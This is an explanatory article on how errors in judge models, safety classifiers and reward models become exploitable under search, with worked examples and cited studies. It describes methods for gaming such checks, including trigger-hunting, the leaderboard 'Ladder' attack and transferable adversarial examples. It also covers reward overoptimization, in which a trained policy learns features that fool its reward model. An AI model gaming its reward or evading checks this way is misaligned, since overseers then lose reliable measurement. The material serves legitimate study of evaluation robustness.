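# Do a judge model's errors stay random once someone profits from finding them?

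## What does it mean for a judge model's errors to be random?

A judge model is a machine-learning model that reads an input and returns a verdict or a score. Companies and researchers use judge models for checking that would otherwise need a person, and most of these models take one of three forms. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted with what to grade. It may compare two answers or work through a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. A safety classifier reads a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and allows or blocks it. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts another model (the policy) so that its answers score higher. These forms overlap. LLM judges also supply training rewards, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a newer kind of classifier that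 reads a rubric and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The LLM judges in that comparison cost 16 to 357 times as much.

All judge models are sometimes wrong. Suppose a retailer lets an LLM judge decide refund claims worth $200 each. Approving a false claim is a false positive, and rejecting an honest one is a false negative. Staff check a sample of old claims by hand and find that the judge approved 1% of the false ones. At that rate, 10,000 false claims a year would lead to 100 wrong payments and a loss of $20,000, which may well be less than the retailer would pay people to read every claim.

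Gupta and Joshi (2026) write these rates as conditional probabilities in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. Let r* be 1 if a correct judge would accept the input and 0 otherwise, and let r be the actual judge's verdict. The false positive rate is P(r = 1 | r* = 0), and the false negative rate is P(r = 0 | r* = 1). So the retailer's 1% is a share of the false claims, not of the approved ones, averaged over whatever false claims were in the sample. Honest customers will complain about false negatives because their valid claims are rejected. Cheats gain from false positives and keep quiet, so those are the errors that someone might seek out.

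### Repeating and spreading

The word "random" conflates two questions about that 1%. One is whether the judge repeats a mistake when it gets the same claim again. The other is whether it also makes that mistake on other claims that have something in common with the first.

A run-to-run error comes and goes when the judge reads the same input again, while a fixed error returns every time. Errors can also be random or systematic in how they are spread across inputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction for training, but the definition also works well in other settings. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the input is truly good or bad. It is systematic if it depends on some other feature of the input, called the trigger, such as a particular keyword.

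An answer to one question doesn't settle the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| **Run-to-run error** | Every false claim has a 1% chance of approval, drawn afresh at each reading. Egashira and colleagues build this kind on purpose by flipping a correct checker's verdicts with a fixed probability. | False claims with a photo of a torn box pass on about half of all readings. One experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey has a trigger that works only half the time. |
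| **Fixed error** | One false claim in a hundred passes, the same ones every time, and they have nothing in common. A stray wrong entry in an answer key comes close: the judge always accepts that one wrong answer, and other questions are unaffected. | Every false claim with a photo of a torn box passes, every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. |

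The trigger that works on only some runs is the easiest of these to mistake for noise, because a tester who resends one such claim sees it approved, then refused, then approved. But a cheat who knows about the torn box has a 50% chance of approval per claim, rather than the 1% implied by the retailer's figures.

A fixed random error is the opposite case. The judge wrongly accepts the same claim every time, but the cheat learns nothing from it about how to write the next claim. Real checkers have many fixed errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) deals with those in a deployed suite of programming tests, where a wrong program that gets through a gap once will get through on every run. That repetition doesn't show whether the gap also lets through other wrong programs.

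A cheat can exploit only some systematic errors. A judge might misgrade maths questions whose correct answer is above 10,000, but the person answering can't choose what the correct answer is. If the refund judge were too generous to claims from one warehouse, a customer would need some way to get goods from that warehouse. An exploitable error is a false positive that someone can trigger on purpose, at a profit. Wrongly approving a refund because of a photo of a torn box is one example, since boxes are easy to tear.

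### Why temperature zero is nearly deterministic

Engineers who want to reduce run-to-run errors usually lower the temperature setting. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every candidate. At temperature 1, the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities those scores imply. At temperature 0, it always takes the candidate with the highest score. Not every vendor offers this choice. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their other LLM judges at 0 but had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0.

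The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the model doesn't sample tokens at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, all identical for their first 102 tokens.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order can change with how busy the server is, because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the software picks its order of additions to suit that size. Another user's request, arriving at the same moment, can therefore change the last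 digits of the scores behind a refund decision. A popular explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit.

Those last digits matter only when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's token choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, or 0.19%. All 62 came from the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, and rerunning the texts alone changed nothing. At that rate, a judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would have about one changed token on average. Most such changes will be harmless, but a changed word early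 in the reasoning can change the rest of it. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, so the changes aren't noise in the ordinary sense. This result is consistent with a small set of arithmetic paths, where traffic determines which one a request takes.

When the same model ran at full 32-bit precision, none of its choices changed, but it used roughly twice the memory and computation. Another remedy for nondeterminism is to keep the order of additions the same at every batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt software that does this.

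But making a judge deterministic turns run-to-run errors into fixed ones, and by itself need not lower the average error rate. Suppose a judge answers with a single token, "approve" or "refuse", and at temperature 1 it approves one false claim on 60 readings out of 100 and another on 40 out of 100. At temperature 0 it approves the first claim every time and refuses the second every time, so its average error rate on the two claims is still 50%. The engineer could instead keep temperature 1 and fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. (This makes the draws repeatable but doesn't control batching, a distinction that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes clearly.) If each of 1,000 false claims has a 1% chance of approval, about ten will still pass, but now the same ten will pass whenever anyone sends them.

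### How often LLM judges reverse their verdicts

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the question. The rate varied widely across questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10, while for each model 8 questions had a rate above 20%, with a maximum of 56%. At temperature 0, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

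These figures overstate ordinary run-to-run error for two reasons. Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by choosing pairs of good, closely matched answers (the judges' average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions, so some of the apparent randomness is a systematic error caused by answer order.

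In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this more cleanly by holding the answers, their order and the judge's version constant, setting the temperature to 0, and running each comparison ten times. The paper reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is nearly double Yagubyan's measure when reversals are rare. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the share was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.71% on another benchmark. Some of the repeated calls may have returned stored replies, in which case the true rates are higher. This instability is mostly tolerable for anyone who only wants averages. For example, with Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs.

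Ayyagari's numbers also show that run-to-run errors needn't be random in the strict sense. If every comparison had been equally unstable, a 4.94% disagreement rate would have produced at least one reversal in about 23% of comparisons over ten runs. Gemini reversed itself on only 12.5% of them, and on those the disagreement rate was close to 40%. The instability was concentrated in a minority of inputs, probably the close calls. Being a close call is a feature of the input, so a cheat could aim for it.

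None of this measures accuracy. Two different verdicts on one input can't both be right, so a disagreement rate of 4.94% implies an error rate of at least half that, about 2.5%. The true rate may be higher, because repeating an input doesn't reveal errors the judge makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that it can be much higher. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, sixteen judges at temperature 0 averaged 0.943 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, at 0.992, yet its verdicts differed from the human labels on 19% of comparisons, excluding those the humans called a tie. Preferences are subjective, but on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, it got 35% wrong.

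Qwen 3 8B also had the strongest position bias of all the judges. When Norman and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders, the first position's win rate was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. This error is systematic, and anyone who controls the order can trigger it. The retailer could rerun such a judge many times and see almost perfect consistency despite the bias.

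### Same judge, different inputs

Searching for a judge model's errors changes which inputs the judge sees, so an error rate measured on ordinary inputs no longer applies. This kind of attack can work without altering the judge.

The refund example shows this in one line of arithmetic. Let q be the share of false claims that carry the trigger, let a be the judge's rate of approving false claims with the trigger, and let b be its rate for those without it. Then

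false positive rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose the judge always approves a false claim with a photo of a torn box (a = 1) and never any other (b = 0). Last year 1% of false claims had such a photo, so the staff measured 1%, correctly. This year word gets around and 60% have one. The false positive rate is now 60%, and 10,000 false claims cost $1.2 million instead of $20,000. The values of a and b are what they always were. Only q moved. If the errors had been random, a and b would both have been 1%, q would have cancelled out of the formula, and no change in what people wrote could have shifted the rate per claim. (Sending more claims would still buy more approvals, at a cost per attempt.)

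Any process that tries many inputs and keeps those the judge scores highly can raise q. This is called optimization pressure, and it can come from a training algorithm that reinforces whatever the judge scored highly or from a group of customers swapping tips. In Egashira and colleagues' training runs, one built-in flaw raised the false positive rate to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, although the checker's code never changed.

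A judge's inputs can change even when no one is looking for its errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that grades answers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%. Stronger models presumably write more convincing wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi also note that almost all the published error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs.

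A larger sample of ordinary claims can still miss the trigger. If one false claim in 10,000 carries it, a hand-checked sample of 1,000 false claims has about a 90% chance of containing no claims with the trigger. The staff would then report a false positive rate of zero, even though the judge approves every claim that shows a torn box.

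## What can a search gain from errors that really are random?

Suppose the refund judge has no torn-box trigger, and every false claim has the same 1% chance of approval. A cheat then can't improve the odds by learning what to write in a claim. But the cheat can still keep submitting claims, and will need 100 on average to get one approved.

### The price of a lucky approval

If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, which is 100 here. Half of all searches succeed within 69 tries, but one in twenty needs about 300 or more. Suppose each try costs the cheat $0.05, perhaps for a language model to write the claim and a script to send it, and a refusal has no further consequences. An approval then costs $5 on average and brings in $200.

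So an error can be random and still be worth looking for. Each try earns 1% of $200 on average, or $2, which is 40 times what it costs. At these prices the search pays as long as the false positive rate is above 0.05/200, or one in 4,000. (A penalty for refused claims would change the sum.)

The cost of the second approval depends on whether the error is fixed. If it is, the cheat sends about 100 differently worded claims and finds one that the judge will approve every time. When the cheat can reuse that claim for other orders, each further refund takes one try, so 100 refunds cost $5 plus 99 × $0.05, or $9.95. With run-to-run errors, a claim that passed yesterday has the same 1% chance today as any other, and 100 refunds cost $500. The retailer could remove most of the advantage of a fixed random error by refusing exact duplicates, since a near-copy of an approved claim is no more likely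 to pass than any other claim. Refusing duplicates wouldn't work against the torn box, which helps any claim that shows it.

Many systems limit retries instead. If the retailer allows 20 tries per order and the errors are run-to-run, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 10,000 false claims a year, the retailer would make about 1,800 wrong payments and lose about $364,000, compared with 100 payments and $20,000 if everyone tried once. The judge's error rate per reading is 1% in both cases. The cheat uses 18 tries per order on average, at a cost of $0.91, and dividing that by 18% shows that an approval still costs $5. The limit caps how much the cheat can get out of one order, which helps only if orders are hard to get.

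### Keeping the highest score

Many judges return a score, so a search can keep the candidate that scores highest. If 1,000 answers are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus a random error from a normal distribution centered on zero, the largest error is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The winner's score then overstates its quality by that amount on average, although it is no better than the other 999 answers.

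This illusion grows slowly. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 4.9 for the best of a million. The reason is that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Among N candidates the largest error should lie near the point where N·e^(−x²/2) equals 1, which gives x = √(2 ln N). (The formula is a little high for small N: it gives 3.7 for 1,000.)

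If the judge makes a new random error each time, scoring the winner again gives a score that luck hasn't inflated, because the new error is zero on average. If the error is fixed, the second score repeats the first and seems to confirm it. So an engineer who sets the temperature to 0 to get a steadier judge also loses the easiest way to notice lucky winners.

In practice candidates differ in quality, and selection then finds some real quality along with the luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the simplest case. Let X be the true quality and Z an independent error, both normal with mean zero. A candidate with score x then has an expected true quality of

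x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent advantage is real. The best of 1,000 candidates would score 4.6 standard deviations of quality but have a true quality of about 2.3, which is still a large improvement over a random pick. With this kind of noise, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so a harder search wastes effort but doesn't make the result worse.

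### Building a candidate out of earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that the searcher chose all the candidates in advance. A searcher who uses the scores of earlier candidates to build a new one can gain far more from the same noise. The best-studied case is a test set whose hidden answers are used to score many submissions.

Suppose the retailer wants to buy a fraud detector and ranks the vendors' programs by how accurately they label 10,000 old claims as true or false. A program's score differs from its true accuracy only because of which claims happened to be in the test. This error is fixed, because the same list of labels always gets the same score. It is also random for any program whose author hasn't seen earlier scores.

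Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a competitor can collect this luck. To make the fraud obvious, assume that half the claims are false and nothing in them distinguishes true from false, so no program can do better than 50% on new claims. The vendor does the following:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random labels. Each list gets about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50, or half a percentage point.
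2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%, about 500 of them. They average 5,040 right answers, so a kept list has a 50.4% chance of being right on any one claim.
3. For each claim, take the label that most of the kept lists give. On average 252 of the 500 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 11. This tiny surplus is enough to make the majority right on about 57% of the test claims.
4. Submit the majority's labels as the final entry.

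The program scores 57% on the leaderboard and 50% on new claims. If the vendor had just kept the best of the 1,000 random lists, the leaderboard score would have been 51.6%, which is 3.24 standard deviations of half a point each above 50%.

The general rule follows from step 3. With n test claims, each kept list has an edge of order 1/√n on every claim. The expected surplus of right votes from k lists is therefore of order k/√n, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. The ratio of the two gives a false gain of order √(k/n). For k lists fixed in advance, the false gain is of order √(log k / n). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, these expressions come to 0.32 and 0.026, without the constant factors that the following percentages include.

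| Random lists submitted | Reported accuracy of the best single list | Reported accuracy of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

A test set's errors are random for any single list, but they aren't independent across lists. If two lists agree on most claims, luck shifts their scores by similar amounts. The combined list agrees with every lucky list the vendor found slightly more often than chance, so it benefits a little from the luck of each. A cheat can't exploit the refund judge at the start of this section this way, because that judge's yes to one claim is unrelated to its answer on any other.

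*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same contrast by how much data a tester needs. If someone fixes m questions in advance, the number of samples needed to answer them all accurately grows only with log m. If later questions can depend on earlier answers and the tester reports plain averages, the number grows in proportion to m. A single round of adaptation is enough to cause this faster growth, and the vendor's attack has only one round because every submission before the last is a blind guess.

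Random errors can inflate a score even when nobody is cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an ordinary analyst in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, with 10,000 attributes that were pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%, because the analyst had used those examples both to choose the attributes and to grade the result.

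Both groups also devised repairs that limit how much each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and repeats the old score otherwise. Only about seven of 1,000 random lists will set a new record, so the vendor learns almost nothing about the other 993. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's reported score was off by no more than one would expect by luck from the best of k random lists.

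The Ladder's protection depends on identifying who makes each submission. A vendor with many accounts gets a separate set of answers on each one, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy.

Ordinary competition does much less damage than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt looked at 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, far more than the precision of about 1/√n that the attack needs. Yet the leading entries did slightly better on the unused part of the test than on the public part. Most competitors only want to know whether their latest idea beat their last one, and learning that reveals little about the test data.

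### Sampling until the judge accepts

A search can also be honest. A developer might have a language model write many answers to a hard question and submit one that a judge accepts. This developer wants a right answer, so every false positive is a nuisance. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but which answer the developer submits depends on the judge.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let π be the chance that a sampled answer is right, T the judge's acceptance rate for right answers and F its false positive rate. Each sample is accepted with probability s = Tπ + F(1 − π). If the developer draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the chance of submitting a right answer is

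(Tπ / s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracket is the chance that the judge accepts any answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front doesn't contain N, so it sets a ceiling that more sampling can't raise. Take a judge with T = 90% and F = 1%. If the model is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 91%. If the model is right 1% of the time, the ceiling is 48%, and at 0.1% it is 8%. The judge is the same in all three cases, and its errors are random. On the hardest questions, wrong answers outnumber right ones by so much that most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong.

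This gives the developer a reason to stop early. Suppose half the questions are easy, with π = 10%, half are hard, with π = 0.1%, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Most of the easy questions get an accepted answer within the first couple of dozen samples, and it is usually correct. After that, nearly all newly accepted answers are to hard questions and are wrong. The best stopping point is about 24 samples, and by 1,000 samples the benefit has vanished, even if sampling is free.

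Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the short test suites of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the judge, and a much more thorough suite to determine which programs were correct. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Programs that passed were also wrong more often if they came from weaker models. The formula predicts some of this, since weaker models have a lower π. But the effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so these false positives weren't spread at random.

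When the judge gives scores, the developer can submit the highest-scoring of N answers, a method called best-of-N. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse it through the judge's ROC curve, a plot of T against F as the acceptance threshold changes. A strict threshold accepts almost nothing and corresponds to the bottom-left corner, where both rates are zero. As N grows, the winning answer comes from ever higher scores, so only that corner of the curve matters. If the curve starts at the corner with slope m, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

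mπ / (mπ + 1 − π).

The slope m is the ratio of how often right answers get the very highest scores to how often wrong answers do. With π = 10%, the ceiling is 53% for a judge with a slope of 10 and 92% for one with a slope of 100. The developer reaches the same ceiling by resampling until an answer clears a very strict threshold. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

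Tests at small N can't show which of these ceilings applies. At N = 2, the only property of the judge that affects accuracy is the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, which is an average over the whole curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that any set of results up to a given N is compatible with a final accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. They saw a milder version of this on one school maths question, where several judges gave almost identical results up to N = 3 and then diverged.

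### Errors with heavy tails

The slow growth of √(2 ln N) depends on large errors being extremely rare. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, for x of at least 1, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 10 and one in a million above 100. If errors are normally distributed, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the largest error only from 3.2 to 4.9.

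Heavy tails also change what a very high score means. With normal errors, a very high score usually combines good quality with good luck, because two moderately rare things are likelier together than one extremely rare thing. With heavy-tailed errors, a single enormous error is the likelier explanation, and the candidate's quality is probably ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors that are independent of quality. They consider what happens as the minimum score for accepting a candidate keeps rising. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted candidates rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, expected quality falls back to that of a random candidate.

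This matters for training because the usual safeguard relies on the errors having light tails. When engineers train a policy on a reward model's scores, they often penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. They measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's outputs of log(new probability / old probability). Choosing the best of N samples gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000.

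If scores are normal, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this bound in its proofs. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9, so its gain of 3.24 standard deviations is close to the limit of 3.4.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a lot while barely changing its behavior. In the 1/x³ example, outputs with an error above 1,000 occur once in a billion samples. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 samples also raises the average by about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. It is nearly identical to the original policy except for a few vastly overrated outputs.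 Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, a policy can make the average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The two open reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, didn't seem to have this problem. Their scores looked light-tailed, although one plot for the larger model, on random text, was ambiguous. They also ran a search for text with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. This is limited evidence, since the models are small and old and no search can cover all possible texts. But a designer can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the score. For example, a judge that only approves or refuses a $200 refund can't make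 a $2 million mistake on one claim, while a judge that decides how much compensation to pay might.

### Why the true score can fall

In 2022, before this work on tails, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a search goes on for too long. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in their place and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised answers against those, either by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning. The small models' scores kept climbing, but the gold reward rose and then declined. They called this overoptimization.

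With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they could fit the gold reward by two short formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data for them raised the peak.

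In a recent theory by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This fit their experiments well as M varied from 600 to 300,000, although log M without the square root fit about equally well for their smallest reward model. If the square root is right, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

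Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because it would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the score but never fall (see the formula for selection on noise). Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that Gao's reward models had them. But they think it more likely that the errors depended on quality, since the models they tested had light tails.

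One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes to spoil a search. Let true quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores outstanding and terrible candidates exactly, but for ordinary ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary candidate with a lucky error, because a genuine 10 is so much rarer. However high the searcher sets the bar, the expected quality of what clears it levels off. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the ordinary candidates need slightly less luck, but the search stalls either way.)

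Quality keeps falling as the search continues only if the candidates with the largest errors are worse than the ones they displace. Dorner and colleagues reach a similar condition for answers that are either right or wrong. They find that best-of-N can lose accuracy with more samples only if, somewhere on the judge's scale, a higher score means an answer is less likely to be right. Kwa and colleagues suspect that heavily optimised answers contain features that raise the reward model's score but would lower a correct judge's score. Such a feature is a trigger, and a policy that learns to produce it no longer depends on chance to get a high score.

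## Why do attackers of classifiers find errors that repeat and transfer?

A trained classifier computes a score from patterns in the input and compares that score with a threshold, so inputs with similar patterns usually get the same verdict. When the classifier misjudges one input, it tends to misjudge similar ones too. Its errors would be random only if the score jumped up and down between almost identical inputs, which rarely happens with ordinary training.

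Most of what researchers know about such errors comes from image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to a photo too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Many also transfer, meaning they fool other classifiers, including ones with a different design and different training photos. If attacks on a public model transferred to the refund judge, a cheat could practice on that model and send the retailer only the claims that fooled it.

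### How an error rate implies a nearby error

Classifiers that fail on tiny deliberate changes often handle much larger random ones well. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that these two facts are consistent.

We can treat a photo made of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong verdicts is flat and lies at distance d from the photo, and that we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number.

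1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the photo across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever n is.
2. The photo crosses the wall when that part exceeds d. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.
3. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

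A typical noise vector has length about σ√n, because each of its n numbers adds about σ² to its squared length. For a photo with 150,000 numbers, a common size in the ImageNet collection, that is about 390σ. At that distance, 99% of noisy copies still get the right label, but in one particular direction there is an error nearly 170 times closer to the original photo.

Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary, so it doesn't help move the input across. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross by changing each number by about 0.006σ. These changes add up because they all push the same way, like the slightly lucky lists in the leaderboard attack.

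A tester who adds noise can easily miss this. Halving the noise level cuts the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000, although the decision boundary hasn't moved. The errors are systematic, because they all lie beyond the same boundary and moving an input in that direction triggers them. But even at the full noise level they look random, since one noisy copy in a hundred fails for no visible reason.

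Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked. For each test photo they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, and then searched for the nearest error. Most photos came out close to the flat-wall prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. (When any wrong label would do, the search found a lemur at 0.024. A typical noise vector at that level has a length of 31.4.)

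A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, at a given error rate, no boundary keeps the errors farther from a typical noisy photo than a flat one does. The theorem doesn't cover the clean photo at the center, and Ford and colleagues found an exception there, a handwritten-digit classifier that resisted small changes better without making fewer errors in noise. It had gone through adversarial training, in which engineers attack a network while training it and teach it the correct label for each attack.

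### Rival explanations of transfer

The formula gives the distance to the decision boundary but not its direction, and transfer depends on direction. Suppose a second classifier also has a flat boundary 2.33σ away, and the shortest routes to the two boundaries form an angle θ. A step aimed at the first boundary must be 1/cos θ times as long to cross the second, or twice as long at 60 degrees. Two directions picked at random in 150,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the step would typically have to be several hundred times as long. Geometry alone therefore predicts almost no transfer, so if attacks do transfer, something in training must have aligned the boundaries.

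Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers share errors because of the data. In their setup, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature is any function f of the input, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every input. Some useful features are real patterns in photos but are not robust, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them along with the rest.

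To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo slightly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the photo with that class. To a person, the photos simply looked mislabelled, such as a clear picture of a dog marked "cat". They trained new classifiers on these photos and tested them on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, a classifier got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A critic showed that the visible features still carried a little information about the random labels, so a harder version of the test is more convincing. In that version, all photos of a given class got the same wrong label, so anything a person could see pointed to a wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7% right on ordinary photos, which would be very unlikely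 if the alterations had exploited only quirks of the original classifier.

On this account, classifiers trained on similar data should pick up similar fragile features, so attacks should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned the most from the altered photos were also fooled most often by the original network's attacks. But some attacks are just glitches. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately built attacks that don't transfer, and a network couldn't learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that the fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, and uses this to build attacks that push other networks toward a chosen wrong label.

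A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Suppose a layer has 20 dimensions and has to represent 100 features, as in the small models that Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied. The features' directions must then overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, a reading of feature j returns

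aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i.

On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum of their overlaps is small. An attacker can choose many unrelated features whose overlaps all push in the same direction and increase each one slightly.

In one artificial task, whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied which features appeared together. When features appeared independently, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. Stronger correlations made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial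 examples.

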